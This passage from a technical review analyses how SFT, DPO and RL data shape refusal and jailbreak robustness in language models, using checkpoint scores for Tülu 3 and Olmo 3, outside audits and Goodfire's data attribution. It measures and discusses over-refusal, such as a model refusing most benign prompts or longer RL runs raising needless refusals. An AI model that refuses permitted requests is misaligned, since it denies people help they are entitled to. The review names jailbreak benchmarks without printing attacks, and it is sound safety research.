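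One harmless set is almost 90 times larger than the other, and their content also differs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of content. Only the much smaller set reduced over-refusal, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to having more data.

Zbib and colleagues varied the harmless half of their DPO data. Each run used 10,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones. For harmful prompts, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected response was a harmful answer. For harmless prompts, both responses were helpful in version 1. In version 2, the rejected response was a refusal, so the pairs directly taught the model not to refuse harmless requests. The table gives the percentages of harmless and harmful prompts refused, in that order.

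| Model | After SFT | DPO, version 1 | DPO, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |

The two versions gave almost the same results. In three models, DPO reduced refusals of harmful prompts, even though half the pairs taught the model to refuse them. The drop appeared even with version 1, which never marked refusals as bad responses. Version 2 did, which might have contributed to its drop. In Llama 3, DPO increased both kinds of refusal. The fifth model, Fanar, has no directly measured result for version 2.

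These differences are hard to interpret because the results can be unstable. Zbib and colleagues ran version 1 on Llama 3 with the training file arranged in different orders. Over-refusal was 29.5 percent with harmless examples first and 74.8 percent with harmful examples first. The training software probably reshuffled the examples, so the order may not have caused the difference. This 45-point difference between two runs on the same data is much larger than the three-point gap between versions 1 and 2.

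There was also no DPO run without harmful prompts, so the difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints doesn't show what the safety pairs contributed.

### When DPO seems to do nothing

Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times while building the Manacá models, but it never made the models refuse harmful requests. In the second and most informative attempt, the preferred responses were refusals and the rejected ones were harmful answers that the model itself had written. By the end of training, the model favoured the refusal in practically every training pair, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

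The training figures help explain how this can happen. In DPO, the "reward" for a response is usually β × log(p / p₀), where p is the response's probability under the model being trained and p₀ is its probability under the reference model. Menezes and colleagues used β = 0.1, and the average reward for the preferred responses was 0.85. Dividing by β gives 8.5, so a typical refusal became e^8.5, or about 4,900, times more likely. The average reward for the rejected responses was 1.03 lower, at −0.18, so a typical harmful answer became about one sixth as likely as before.

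A particular refusal can become 4,900 times more likely and still be very unlikely, because the probability of any exact long response is tiny. If it started at one in a trillion, it would rise to only about one in 200 million. Much of the increase could also come from later words, which matter only once the model has begun to refuse. If the chance of opening with a refusal rose from 0.1 to 5 percent, a model that always picks the most likely next word would still comply every time. Menezes and colleagues give a similar explanation and advise developers to check what a model actually writes.

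The starting model refused almost no harmful requests, so it had plenty of room to improve. The training may have been too weak, since the second attempt used a learning rate of 0.000001 for 153 steps. Guan and colleagues used the same β on a model of similar size, also with a small set of added weights, but their learning rate was 50 times higher. About 42 steps were enough to almost eliminate help with harmful requests under the jailbreak. Their model already refused most plain harmful requests, which probably made the task easier, but the comparison is still a good reason not to attribute the result to DPO itself. The test was also small. A model that refuses 15 percent of harmful requests would refuse none out of 16 about 7 percent of the time.

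The first two DPO attempts used the previous generation of the model. The third started from the same checkpoint as the SFT run that eventually worked, and used about 28,400 preference pairs from another project. Even the third is not a matched comparison of DPO with SFT, because the examples and training settings differed.

An experiment can also find no effect if the paired responses are too similar, such as two refusals of the same request. The original PKU-SafeRLHF data had a milder version of this problem, and the first 500 pairs lowered harmful help by less than two points.

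*Value Drifts* (2025), which tracks the values that models express about contested topics, found something similar outside safety. SFT largely set these values, and preference tuning on standard datasets rarely changed them, because the preferred and rejected responses tended to express similar values and so gave the model little to learn from. When the researchers built pairs with a controlled difference in values, preference tuning could change the model's values, and the outcome depended on the method. The first result alone is therefore not enough to credit SFT with a model's values.

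A third explanation is a ceiling effect, where, as with saturation in SFT, the score has little room left to improve. Guan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 14B are a clear example:

| Test of Qwen2.5 14B | Harmful help before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreak that suppresses refusals | 21.7% | 4.8% |
| Role-play jailbreak | 23.3% | 6.7% |

DPO removed most of the harmful help the model gave under both jailbreaks, but a team that tested only plain requests would have concluded that it had no effect.

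Ceiling effects can hide losses as well. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) trains models to follow safety guidelines they wrote themselves, using SFT and DPO on data from WildJailbreak. For the 14-billion-parameter model, DPO kept the SFT model's safety score and raised the score for answering harmless prompts by 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when an attack searched for prompts to defeat each model, its success rate was 26 points lower against the SFT model than against the original model, and only three points lower against the DPO model.

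Training settings also complicate comparisons between methods. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compares SFT, DPO and RL as ways to train a reasoning model for safety. To give SFT a fair chance, the researchers tried selecting its responses with the reward function from RL and doubling the passes over the data. The learning rate mattered more than either change, so one DPO run at one learning rate is weak evidence about DPO in general.

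### Starting checkpoints and the missing RL experiment

Because each stage inherits earlier training, comparisons of later stages are easiest to interpret when every run starts from the same checkpoint. The experiments vary in this respect:

| Experiment | What changed | Same starting checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment ablation | Safety data in SFT, RL, both or neither | For RL, only between versions with the same SFT data |
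| *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* | Safety data in SFT and the reward model | No, RL starts after different SFT |
| *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* | Kind of safety training | Same pretraining, different SFT |
| Guan and colleagues | Number and contrast of DPO pairs | Yes |
| Xue and colleagues | Harmless data, under SFT and RL | Yes, for the Llama 3 runs |
| Zbib and colleagues | Harmless DPO pairs | Yes, within each model |
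| Menezes and colleagues | DPO or safety SFT | Only for the third DPO attempt |

None of these studies measures how the share of safety prompts affects a large RL run that also trains mathematics, coding and tool use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses only one fixed weight, 5 percent, so its results can't show what 1 or 20 percent would have done. A direct test would start several RL runs from one checkpoint and vary only the weight of the safety prompts. It would need at least two such series, one starting from a checkpoint with safety data in SFT and one without, because the best share for RL may depend on how much the model has already learned.

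Even with a fixed share of safety prompts, the amount of safety training would change during a run. As the model becomes safer, more of these prompts produce only refusals with equal scores, and the model learns nothing from them. A run with a fixed 5 percent share may therefore do most of its safety training early, unless the developer keeps adding requests that the model still gets wrong.

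## Safety scores measured after each stage of released models

Some developers release the versions of a model saved after SFT, DPO and RL, so anyone can run the same safety tests on all three without retraining. The scores are good evidence of when the model's behaviour changed, but much weaker evidence of which data changed it. Even whether the model seems to have become safer or less safe can depend on the test.

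### Scores for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues published safety scores for each stage of Tülu 3, and Ettinger and colleagues later did the same for Olmo 3. Both report an average over a set of safety tests, from 0 to 100, where higher means safer.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
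| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

Both sizes of Tülu 3 scored highest after SFT, lost five or six points in DPO and lost a little more in RL. Those results are consistent with the idea that SFT makes a model safe and later training undoes some of that safety. The Olmo 3 results fit this idea less well. The 32B Instruct model lost about three points in DPO but regained a little in RL, while the 7B Instruct model hardly changed in DPO and lost two points in RL. The Think models started much lower and improved at every stage.

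The score changes don't match the amount of labelled safety data either. The 32B model's score fell during Instruct DPO, even though safety examples make up 10.3 percent of that mix. It might have fallen much further without them. Both Think models gained at least three points during RL, although the RL mix has no safety category.

### What a checkpoint difference measures

The change in a safety score from one checkpoint to the next reflects everything that changed in that stage, so these scores don't measure how much the stage's safety data contributed. A developer can still use them to decide which checkpoint to release or where to look for a problem. If a model refuses a jailbreak after SFT but reliably complies with it after DPO, something in the DPO stage caused the change.

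The choice of checkpoints to compare can also be misleading. Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint, although the table makes the Instruct and Think models look like separate branches. The 7B model's score therefore rose 23.7 points during Instruct SFT, from 65.8 to 89.5, by far the largest change at that size. On a test built around the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, which tells a model to play a character without rules, the score rose from 19.3 to 90.0.

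Some of that gain may come from the switch to answering without written reasoning. Qwen3 8B, which can work either way with the same weights, scores 68.3 on Ettinger and colleagues' safety tests with reasoning on and 78.4 with it off. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif and colleagues found that turning reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points across four sizes of Qwen3. Olmo's 23.7-point rise is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but comparing checkpoints can't separate a change in what the model has learned about safety from a change in how it answers.

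At each stage, Ettinger and colleagues also chose among several candidate checkpoints, using their benchmarks and informal conversations they call "vibe tests". The SFT checkpoint for Think 32B is a weighted average of two models trained at different learning rates. For the Instruct models, they ran RL from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and another that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe tests. Differences between the released checkpoints therefore include the effects of these choices.

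Each safety test score is the average of three evaluation runs. Averaging reduces noise from randomness in the model's answers but not variation between training seeds, so differences of up to a point or two, such as the 0.4-point rise for Instruct 7B in DPO, are weak evidence that the stage changed the average safety score.

### How DPO can look both safer and less safe

That average changes little, but several of the results behind it change more. The average covers six tests, including WildJailbreak, which gives equal weight to refusing adversarial harmful prompts and answering adversarial benign ones. The table gives the results for Instruct 7B.

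| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 87.7 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| Do Anything Now (role-play jailbreaks) | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 |
| JailbreakTrigger (13 kinds of jailbreak) | 84.8 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts refused | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 |
| WildJailbreak, benign prompts answered | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| WildGuardTest (adversarial prompts) | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
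| XSTest (safe and unsafe look-alikes) | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Average of the six tests | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

Whether DPO appears to have made the model safer depends on the test. Its safety score rose by 6.6 points on HarmBench but fell by 8.4 points on the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. Over-refusal improved, with the share of benign WildJailbreak prompts the model answered rising by 8.3 points. The two WildJailbreak changes almost cancel out, so the combined WildJailbreak score stayed at about 84.5.

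The Do Anything Now test wraps jailbreaks around harmful behaviours adapted from HarmBench. DPO raised the HarmBench score but lowered the Do Anything Now score by 7.1 points. The model may have become better at recognising an obvious harmful request and easier to fool with a role-play. Some of the difference may also come from the scoring. Ettinger and colleagues used a classifier to check whether HarmBench responses were safe and whether Do Anything Now responses were refusals, so a vague, harmless answer could pass the first check and fail the second.

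The average also leaves out tests that Ettinger and colleagues held back during development. On one of these, StrongREJECT, which uses a wide range of jailbreaks, the 7B Instruct model's score fell from 93.5 after SFT to 89.2 after DPO. If the average had included that test, it would have fallen slightly instead of rising.

For Instruct 32B, DPO had a much larger effect on WildJailbreak. The model's refusal of harmful prompts dropped from 83.5 to 51.5 percent, while the share of benign prompts it answered rose from 86.9 to 99.6 percent. Because the harmful prompts count for one twelfth of the overall average, the 32-point drop lowered that average by only 2.7 points, and the gain on benign prompts offset 1.1 of those points.

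A model that refuses too much can still get a high average safety score. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Ettinger and colleagues used for comparison, scored 88.5, well above every version of Olmo 3 Think. It refused 99.6 percent of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts but answered only 5.7 percent of the benign ones.

### Separating caution from judgment

A model that refuses fewer harmful prompts and fewer benign ones may only have become less cautious, or it may also have become better or worse at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, offers a rough way to separate these cases.

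Suppose that a model assigns each prompt some level of suspicion and refuses when the level passes a threshold. The levels for harmful prompts form one bell curve and those for benign prompts form another, with the same width. If H is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses and B is the share of benign prompts that it refuses, the distance between the centres of the two curves is:

d = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(B)

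Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. A larger d means the model separates harmful from benign prompts better. Changing only the threshold changes both H and B but not d.

After SFT, the 7B Instruct model refused 80.9 percent of harmful WildJailbreak prompts and 11.9 percent of benign ones, which gives d = 0.87 + 1.18, or about 2.1. After DPO, it refused 72.5 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.6 percent of the benign ones, which gives d = 0.60 + 1.80, or 2.4. On this measure, DPO made the model less cautious but somewhat better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

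The improvement in d is uncertain. WildJailbreak has only 250 benign prompts, so the fall from 11.9 to 3.6 percent represents about 21 prompts, and the calculation assumes two bell curves that real models may not fit. Still, it is a reason not to describe the drop in refusals of harmful prompts as simply a loss of safety. Part of the SFT checkpoint's high refusal rate came from refusing more readily overall, including about one in eight benign prompts.

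### An outside audit of twelve checkpoints

Latif and colleagues tested twelve released versions of Olmo 3 7B with two sets of harmful requests that Ettinger and colleagues did not use. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests in 44 categories, but the Olmo models received only 436 of the requests because of a loading error. The public part of AILuminate has 1,200 requests covering 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, privacy and specialised advice. Each model gave one answer per request, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer was unsafe. In the last two columns of the table, lower numbers are safer.

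| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Olmo's own safety average | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, SFT | 65.8 | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, DPO | 67.7 | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, RL | 70.7 | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, SFT | 89.5 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, DPO | 89.9 | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, RL | 87.6 | 3.9% | 9.8% |

The three measures agree on the large differences but often disagree about individual stages. The Instruct models are safer than the Think models at each stage, and post-training made the models much safer than the base model on both outside tests. DPO raised the unsafe rate on both outside tests in both branches, but it also slightly raised Olmo's own safety average, which indicates an improvement. RL on the Instruct model appears to improve safety on SORRY-Bench and reduce it on the other two measures. Of the four DPO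 and RL steps in the table, only RL on the Think model changed safety in the same direction on all three measures.

DPO made the Instruct model worse on the audit, which used requests without added jailbreaks, but better on HarmBench. The contrast between plain requests and jailbreaks can't explain all of this. The difference may come partly from the topics each test covers. A model could become stricter about cybercrime, for example, and looser about medical or legal advice.

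Some of the differences in the audit are also no larger than the variation between repeat runs. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 3.0 percent for Instruct SFT and 3.9 percent for the final model, Instruct RL, a difference of four responses. When Latif and colleagues reran the Instruct SFT checkpoint with the same settings, its unsafe rate was also 3.9 percent. Only 63 percent of its SORRY-Bench responses were identical in the two runs, even though the model was set to choose the most likely word at every step. The AILuminate result is more reliable, because the checkpoint's unsafe rate was 5.4 percent in the repeat run instead of 4.8, still far below the final model's 9.8 percent.

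The results also depend on the judge. SORRY-Bench comes with its own judge model, which checks whether a response fulfils the harmful request. With that judge, the Instruct model's compliance rate was 14.2 percent after SFT, 24.9 percent after DPO and 24.1 percent after RL. Nearly all of the increase from DPO therefore remains after RL, whereas with the Claude judge, RL brings the model almost back to where it was after SFT.

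The audit of the Olmo models doesn't test for over-refusal, so the model with the lowest unsafe rate isn't necessarily the best. Instruct SFT had the lowest unsafe rate on both sets of requests, but it also refused benign WildJailbreak prompts more often than the other Instruct checkpoints. Part of the apparent loss of safety in DPO may come from correcting this over-refusal.

### Safety-related values

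*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, studied the same Instruct 7B model but tracked the values its answers express across post-training instead of counting unsafe answers. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO, the same pattern as in the outside audit.

They then tried to predict the changes from the DPO data without training a model. For each DPO example, they took differences in the model's internal activity and measured how closely those differences aligned with directions representing particular values. The predicted changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the real ones, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

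Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from the model becoming less willing to refuse. They think their method was probably detecting this one tendency rather than predictable changes in many separate values. If refusing counts as expressing caution, privacy and respect for the law, a drop in refusals will lower all three.

This fits the WildJailbreak results, where DPO made the model refuse all kinds of requests less often. It also makes the prediction more useful for safety than for the study of values, because a developer could estimate before training whether a preference dataset will make a model less likely to refuse. The prediction doesn't show which preference pairs are responsible. Finding them requires tracing the change to individual examples, or removing examples and retraining.

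### RL without SFT or DPO

Five of the twelve checkpoints in the audit are the RL-Zero models. They come closer than the main branches to isolating the effects of different RL data, because all five start from the same base model. One trained on mathematics, one on code, one on instructions with checkable constraints, one on general chat, and one on a mix of all four.

| Training after the base model | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
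|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| Mix | 20.2% | 25.8% |

Training on checkable constraints lowered the SORRY-Bench rate from 39.0 to 10.3 percent without any data labelled as safety data. That is close to the 8.9 percent for Think SFT, whose training mix included almost 90,000 safety examples. Training on general chat made the model substantially less safe than the base model on both tests.

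The chat result is understandable because a base model often gives no useful answer to a request, harmful or not. Rewarding response quality probably made the model better at answering in general, and there may have been few refusals to reward.

The result for checkable constraints is harder to explain. The reward depends only on whether the response meets the constraints, so the model could have learned to write text that meets them but offers little help, which the audit would count as safe. Counting the actual refusals among its answers would help test this. Prompt format is another possible factor, since Latif and colleagues gave the base model raw text to continue and used chat templates for the later checkpoints.

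### The unexplained rise in Olmo 3.1

The largest change during RL in these models came from continuing a run after a model from it had been released. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 steps of RL, let the run continue on the same dataset to 2,300 steps, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. At 128 prompts per step, the first release had trained on about 96,000 prompts, or just under one pass over the dataset, and the second on about 294,000, or nearly three passes.

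The safety average rose 14.8 points, from 68.8 to 83.6, although the dataset has no safety category. The last column of the table shows how much each test contributed to the rise.

| Test | Step 750 | Step 2,300 | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Anything Now | 20.2 | 54.7 | +5.8 |
| HarmBench | 73.5 | 89.7 | +2.7 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 73.3 | 86.4 | +2.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts refused | 25.6 | 71.7 | +3.8 |
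| WildJailbreak, benign prompts answered | 99.7 | 92.3 | −0.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 89.4 | 96.9 | +1.3 |
| XSTest | 93.9 | 91.8 | −0.4 |

The model became far more likely to refuse jailbreaks and somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. The drop in its overall XSTest score is consistent with this. Almost half of the XSTest prompts are unsafe, and a model that refuses more should score higher on those, so the drop suggests that it lost more on the safe prompts than it gained on the unsafe ones.

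At step 750, the model refused 25.6 percent of harmful WildJailbreak prompts and 0.3 percent of benign ones. At step 2,300, it refused 71.7 percent and 7.7 percent. The signal detection measure d, which reflects how well the model tells harmful prompts from benign ones, was about 2.1 at step 750 and about 2.0 at step 2,300. The whole change on WildJailbreak could therefore come from a lower threshold for refusing, with no improvement in telling the prompts apart. The estimate for step 750 is very rough, since 0.3 percent is less than one prompt in 250.

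Not every safety-related score improved. Accuracy on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions, fell from 88.2 to 85.5, and the measure of bias on ambiguous questions rose from 9.2 to 12.3. The longer run seems to have made the model more likely to refuse without making it safer in every sense.

Ettinger and colleagues highlight the longer run's gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, and its five-point drop on a chat test. They don't explain its safety score, which could have several causes.

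**Safety prompts in the chat data.** Some of the chat prompts reused from Tülu 3 may be safety prompts with refusals as their reference answers. The judge is instructed to compare each response with the reference and to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and creativity. Its instructions don't mention harm, but a model that helps with a dangerous request could still lose points for differing from a reference that refuses. Two more passes over the data would repeat that training. The main evidence against this explanation is that the RL-Zero model trained on general chat became less safe, even though its prompts came from the same RL dataset. However, that model started from the base model, while Think 32B already refused many harmful requests, so the same rewards could have affected the two models differently.

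Outside safety, the longer run improved most on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise constraints. Its score rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The RL-Zero model trained only on such constraints was also by far the safest of the five. The table compares the changes during RL in all the Olmo models and includes a competition mathematics test.

| RL training | Change on IFBench | Change on AIME 2025 | Change in safety average |
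|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | +3.0 | +12.1 | −2.3 |
| Instruct 32B | +3.4 | +34.6 | +0.6 |
| Think 7B | +13.3 | +1.9 | +3.0 |
| Think 32B, up to step 750 | +13.2 | +1.8 | +3.5 |
| Think 32B, steps 750 to 2,300 | +20.5 | +5.6 | +14.8 |

Larger gains in instruction following generally went with larger gains in safety, but larger gains in mathematics did not. Five rows are very little evidence, though, and the Think and Instruct models differ in many other ways. It's also unclear why learning to follow formatting constraints would teach a model to refuse jailbreaks.

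A model that reasons more carefully might notice that a role-play disguises a harmful request, and Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the extra training improved the model's reasoning. The Qwen3 results show that reasoning doesn't automatically make a model safer, but they only compare reasoning with no reasoning, so they don't show whether better reasoning helps. If the model had become much better at seeing through disguises, d should probably have risen, and it didn't.

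The safety average may have drifted upwards. There was no KL penalty to hold the model near the DPO checkpoint, so a small side effect of ordinary training could have built up over a long run. A steady drift does not fit the scores perfectly, because the average rose by about 0.5 points per 100 steps up to step 750 and by almost 1 point per 100 steps afterwards. Drift also doesn't explain why the model moved towards refusing.

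If the longer run had made the model leave answers unfinished, some tests might have counted those answers as safe. This is unlikely to explain much, since scores in mathematics and instruction following rose under the same length limit.

The cause is still unknown. The most informative experiment would restart the run from step 750 three times, once with the full data, once without general chat and once without the checkable constraints. If the safety score stopped rising only when the chat prompts were missing, those prompts would be the likely cause, and a further run could remove just the ones whose reference answers are refusals. Each run would take a lot of compute. Ettinger and colleagues report about 1,000 seconds per step for a typical large run, so 1,550 steps would take around 18 days, and the 32B model used 224 GPUs. Testing checkpoints saved between steps 750 and 2,300 would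 take far less compute. It would show whether refusals rose steadily or jumped, and whether they rose at the same time as the IFBench score, but it couldn't identify the cause.

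## Removing training examples and retraining

Checkpoint scores show when a model's behaviour changed. To find out which data changed it, researchers can remove some of the data, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Developers usually remove whole datasets to decide which ones to include in the training mix, while researchers who want to explain a particular behaviour remove individual examples. In both cases, the comparison shows whether the behaviour depended on the removed data, given everything else the model was trained on.

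### Whole datasets in Tülu 3

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues repeated the SFT stage of the 8B Tülu 3 model four times, each time leaving out one group of datasets. The last column shows the average score on their other eleven tests, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat.

| SFT mix | Safety average | Average of the other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 93.1 | 57.1 |
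| Without the three safety datasets | 74.7 | 56.5 |
| Without WildChat | 95.2 | 55.6 |
| Without synthetic "persona" data | 93.9 | 55.3 |
| Without mathematics data | 93.5 | 55.0 |

The safety datasets clearly made the SFT model safer. Removing them lowered its safety average by 18.4 points. Having less training data can't explain the drop, because removing the larger persona data (about 285,000 examples against 111,000) slightly raised the average.

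The model that scored 74.7 still got some safety training from its remaining data. The reduced mix contained 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-4, which had safety training of its own and refused some requests. GPT-4o wrote many of the other responses. Even a model that answered every request would score above zero, because it would be right on 250 of the 450 XSTest prompts. Lambert and colleagues tested two 8B models that other teams had trained with SFT, which scored 43.5 and 47.8. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the older Tülu 2 mix scored 70.7. Tülu 3 scored higher than all three without its safety datasets, so the total effect of safety content in its SFT stage could be much larger than 18.4 points.

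The rise to 95.2 without WildChat is harder to interpret. WildChat users sometimes make risky requests, and GPT-4 sometimes helps, so the conversations may teach the model to comply more often. Removing them also raises the safety share of the mix from 11.8 to 13.2 percent. The 2.1-point rise comes from a single run, so it could also be partly chance. Even if it is real, it is a net effect, so WildChat could still contain useful refusals. Removing the dataset also lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a chat test, from 12.4 to 7.5.

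These runs stopped after SFT, so the 18.4 points are not quite a leave-out effect, which compares final models.

### Are safety data "orthogonal" to other skills?

Lambert and colleagues concluded that their safety data were "generally orthogonal" to their other data, because removing them left most other skills roughly the same. The individual scores mostly support this. Without the safety datasets, scores on the two coding tests, a reading test and an instruction-following test each fell by 1.7 to 1.9 points, and the score on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1.3. The largest of these drops was about a tenth of the drop in safety. Scores on two mathematics tests rose by 0.7 and 1.1.

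The comparison is also slightly unfair to the reduced mix. Lambert and colleagues trained the full mix with five seeds and used the best run as their baseline, but they report only one run for each reduced mix. Scores on the eleven other tests fell by 0.6 points on average, and using the best run as the baseline could account for some of that.

In later work at the same institute, while preparing the SFT mix for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started from a base mix of 100,000 examples, added one kind of data at a time and trained OLMo 2 on each resulting mix. Adding safety data lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, from 23.2 to 14.0, and the score on an instruction-following test from 61.7 to 56.0. But adding instruction-following data also lowered HumanEval, to 14.6, and adding mathematics lowered it to 18.3. Almost any unrelated data may easily disturb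 a weak coding ability. "Orthogonal" seems a fair description of the safety data in Tülu 3's mix, but not of safety data in every mix.

### Prompt domains in Olmo 3's DPO

Ettinger and colleagues also tested the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct by domain. They started with a nearly uniform sample of 100,000 prompts, then left out one domain at a time or gave one domain half of the mix. Some of the results are below, including scores on HumanEval and a second coding test, LiveCodeBench.

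| Preference mix | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 70.0 | 13.8 | 29.8 |
| Base mix | 68.5 | 17.0 | 45.4 |
| Without code | 65.9 | 17.7 | 40.6 |
| Without safety | 51.0 | 18.1 | 35.4 |
| Without instruction following | 48.3 | 18.7 | 34.8 |
| Half code | 51.7 | 18.0 | 36.3 |

Removing the safety prompts lowered the HumanEval score by 17.5 points, nearly seven times the drop from removing the coding prompts. Safety data probably don't help with coding, though, because other results in the same table don't fit that explanation. The LiveCodeBench score rose slightly without the safety prompts, and the HumanEval score fell almost as much when the share of code increased.

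All eleven DPO mixes rank in exactly the same order on HumanEval, which tests coding, and AlpacaEval, which tests chat. This is very unlikely to be chance. Some general change in how the model answers, such as the length or format of its responses, probably affected both scores, and several unrelated changes to the mix seem to have caused it. Ettinger and colleagues warn that the domain of a prompt often doesn't match the domain in which scores improve.

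Each mix has only one reported score, with no repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. A drop of 17.5 points probably isn't, since it is about 29 of HumanEval's 164 problems.

Ettinger and colleagues removed the safety prompts from DPO, which is the experiment needed to measure a leave-out effect. They reported the effect on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat, but not on safety, which is the main problem with using the comparison to work out where safety comes from. If they or anyone else still has those checkpoints, running safety tests on them would take a small fraction of the computing power used for training.

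### Tracing a behaviour to individual examples

A dataset's label is a crude guide to what its examples teach. Training-data attribution ignores the label and looks for the examples behind one specific behaviour. A typical study has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that changed during a stage, and measure how often the model shows it before and after.
2. Give every training example a score for how much it probably contributed to the change.
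3. Remove the examples with the highest scores, or change them, for instance by swapping the preferred and rejected responses.
4. Retrain from the checkpoint at which the stage began, with the same settings.
5. Measure the behaviour again, and compare the result with a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random.

The scores from step 2 are predictions, which retraining tests. The comparison with removing random examples is needed because a smaller training set can weaken a behaviour regardless of which examples are missing.

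Researchers calculate the scores in several ways. The simplest is to have a judge model rate each example. Gradient-based methods estimate how a training step on the example would change the model's behaviour. Other methods compare the model's internal activity on the training example with its activity when it shows the behaviour.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies this last approach to a problem in OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests worded in a particular way, but after DPO it complied with them. Both versions refused when the wording was plainer. Nobody had planted the behaviour, so this is a more realistic test than the poisoned datasets that many attribution studies use.

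Let h(y) be the average internal activity of the SFT model over a response y. For each of 150 test prompts, Goodfire took the response of the DPO model and the response of the SFT model and calculated:

h(DPO response) − h(SFT response)

The average of these differences, v, represents the change in behaviour. Each preference pair in the training data has a similar difference:

d = h(preferred response) − h(rejected response)

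The pair's score is the cosine similarity between v and d, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A high score means the pair pushes the model in the direction it actually moved. As a check, Goodfire added v to the SFT model's internal activity, and the model began to comply with the same kind of request.

In the five pairs with the highest scores, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The five pairs with the lowest scores had the refusal as the preferred response. The preference dataset was therefore training the model both to comply and to refuse, and its net effect for this kind of request pushed the model toward complying.

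### What removal and relabelling did to OLMo 2

Goodfire removed the 30,000 pairs with the highest scores, about 8 percent of the 378,000 in the dataset, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. It then sampled 100 responses to each of 120 new prompts from real chatbot conversations. The rate of harmful responses was 63 percent lower than after DPO on the full dataset. Scores for mathematics, instruction following and over-refusal did not get worse.

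The activity-based scores worked better than a judge model or a gradient-based method when Goodfire removed this many pairs, but both of those worked better when it removed only a small number. Cost may matter more to a developer. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time with the activity-based method, $320 with the gradient-based method and $500 with the judge.

When Goodfire kept the 30,000 pairs but swapped their preferred and rejected responses, the harmful rate fell by 78 percent, with a small drop in mathematics performance. Removing a pair only stops it from training the model to comply, while swapping it also trains the model to refuse. Part of the 78 percent is therefore the effect of new safety training, so the figure isn't a better estimate of how much harm the original pairs did.

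Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled, but whether they were depends on what the labels were meant to measure. OLMo 2's preference data came from a pipeline like Tülu 3's, in which a judge compared responses without rating harmlessness. If the judge ranked a lively answer above a refusal, it may have applied its criteria correctly, and the fault would then be that the criteria left out harmlessness.

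A third experiment filtered the data by which of 20 models had written the responses. Removing the data from the four most problematic models lowered the harmful rate by 84 percent, with no loss in mathematics. This probably removed far more data than the first experiment did. If all 20 models contributed equally and Goodfire dropped every pair that involved one of the four, it would have removed about 37 percent of the pairs. The method is still practical because a developer can exclude a model without scoring any pairs.

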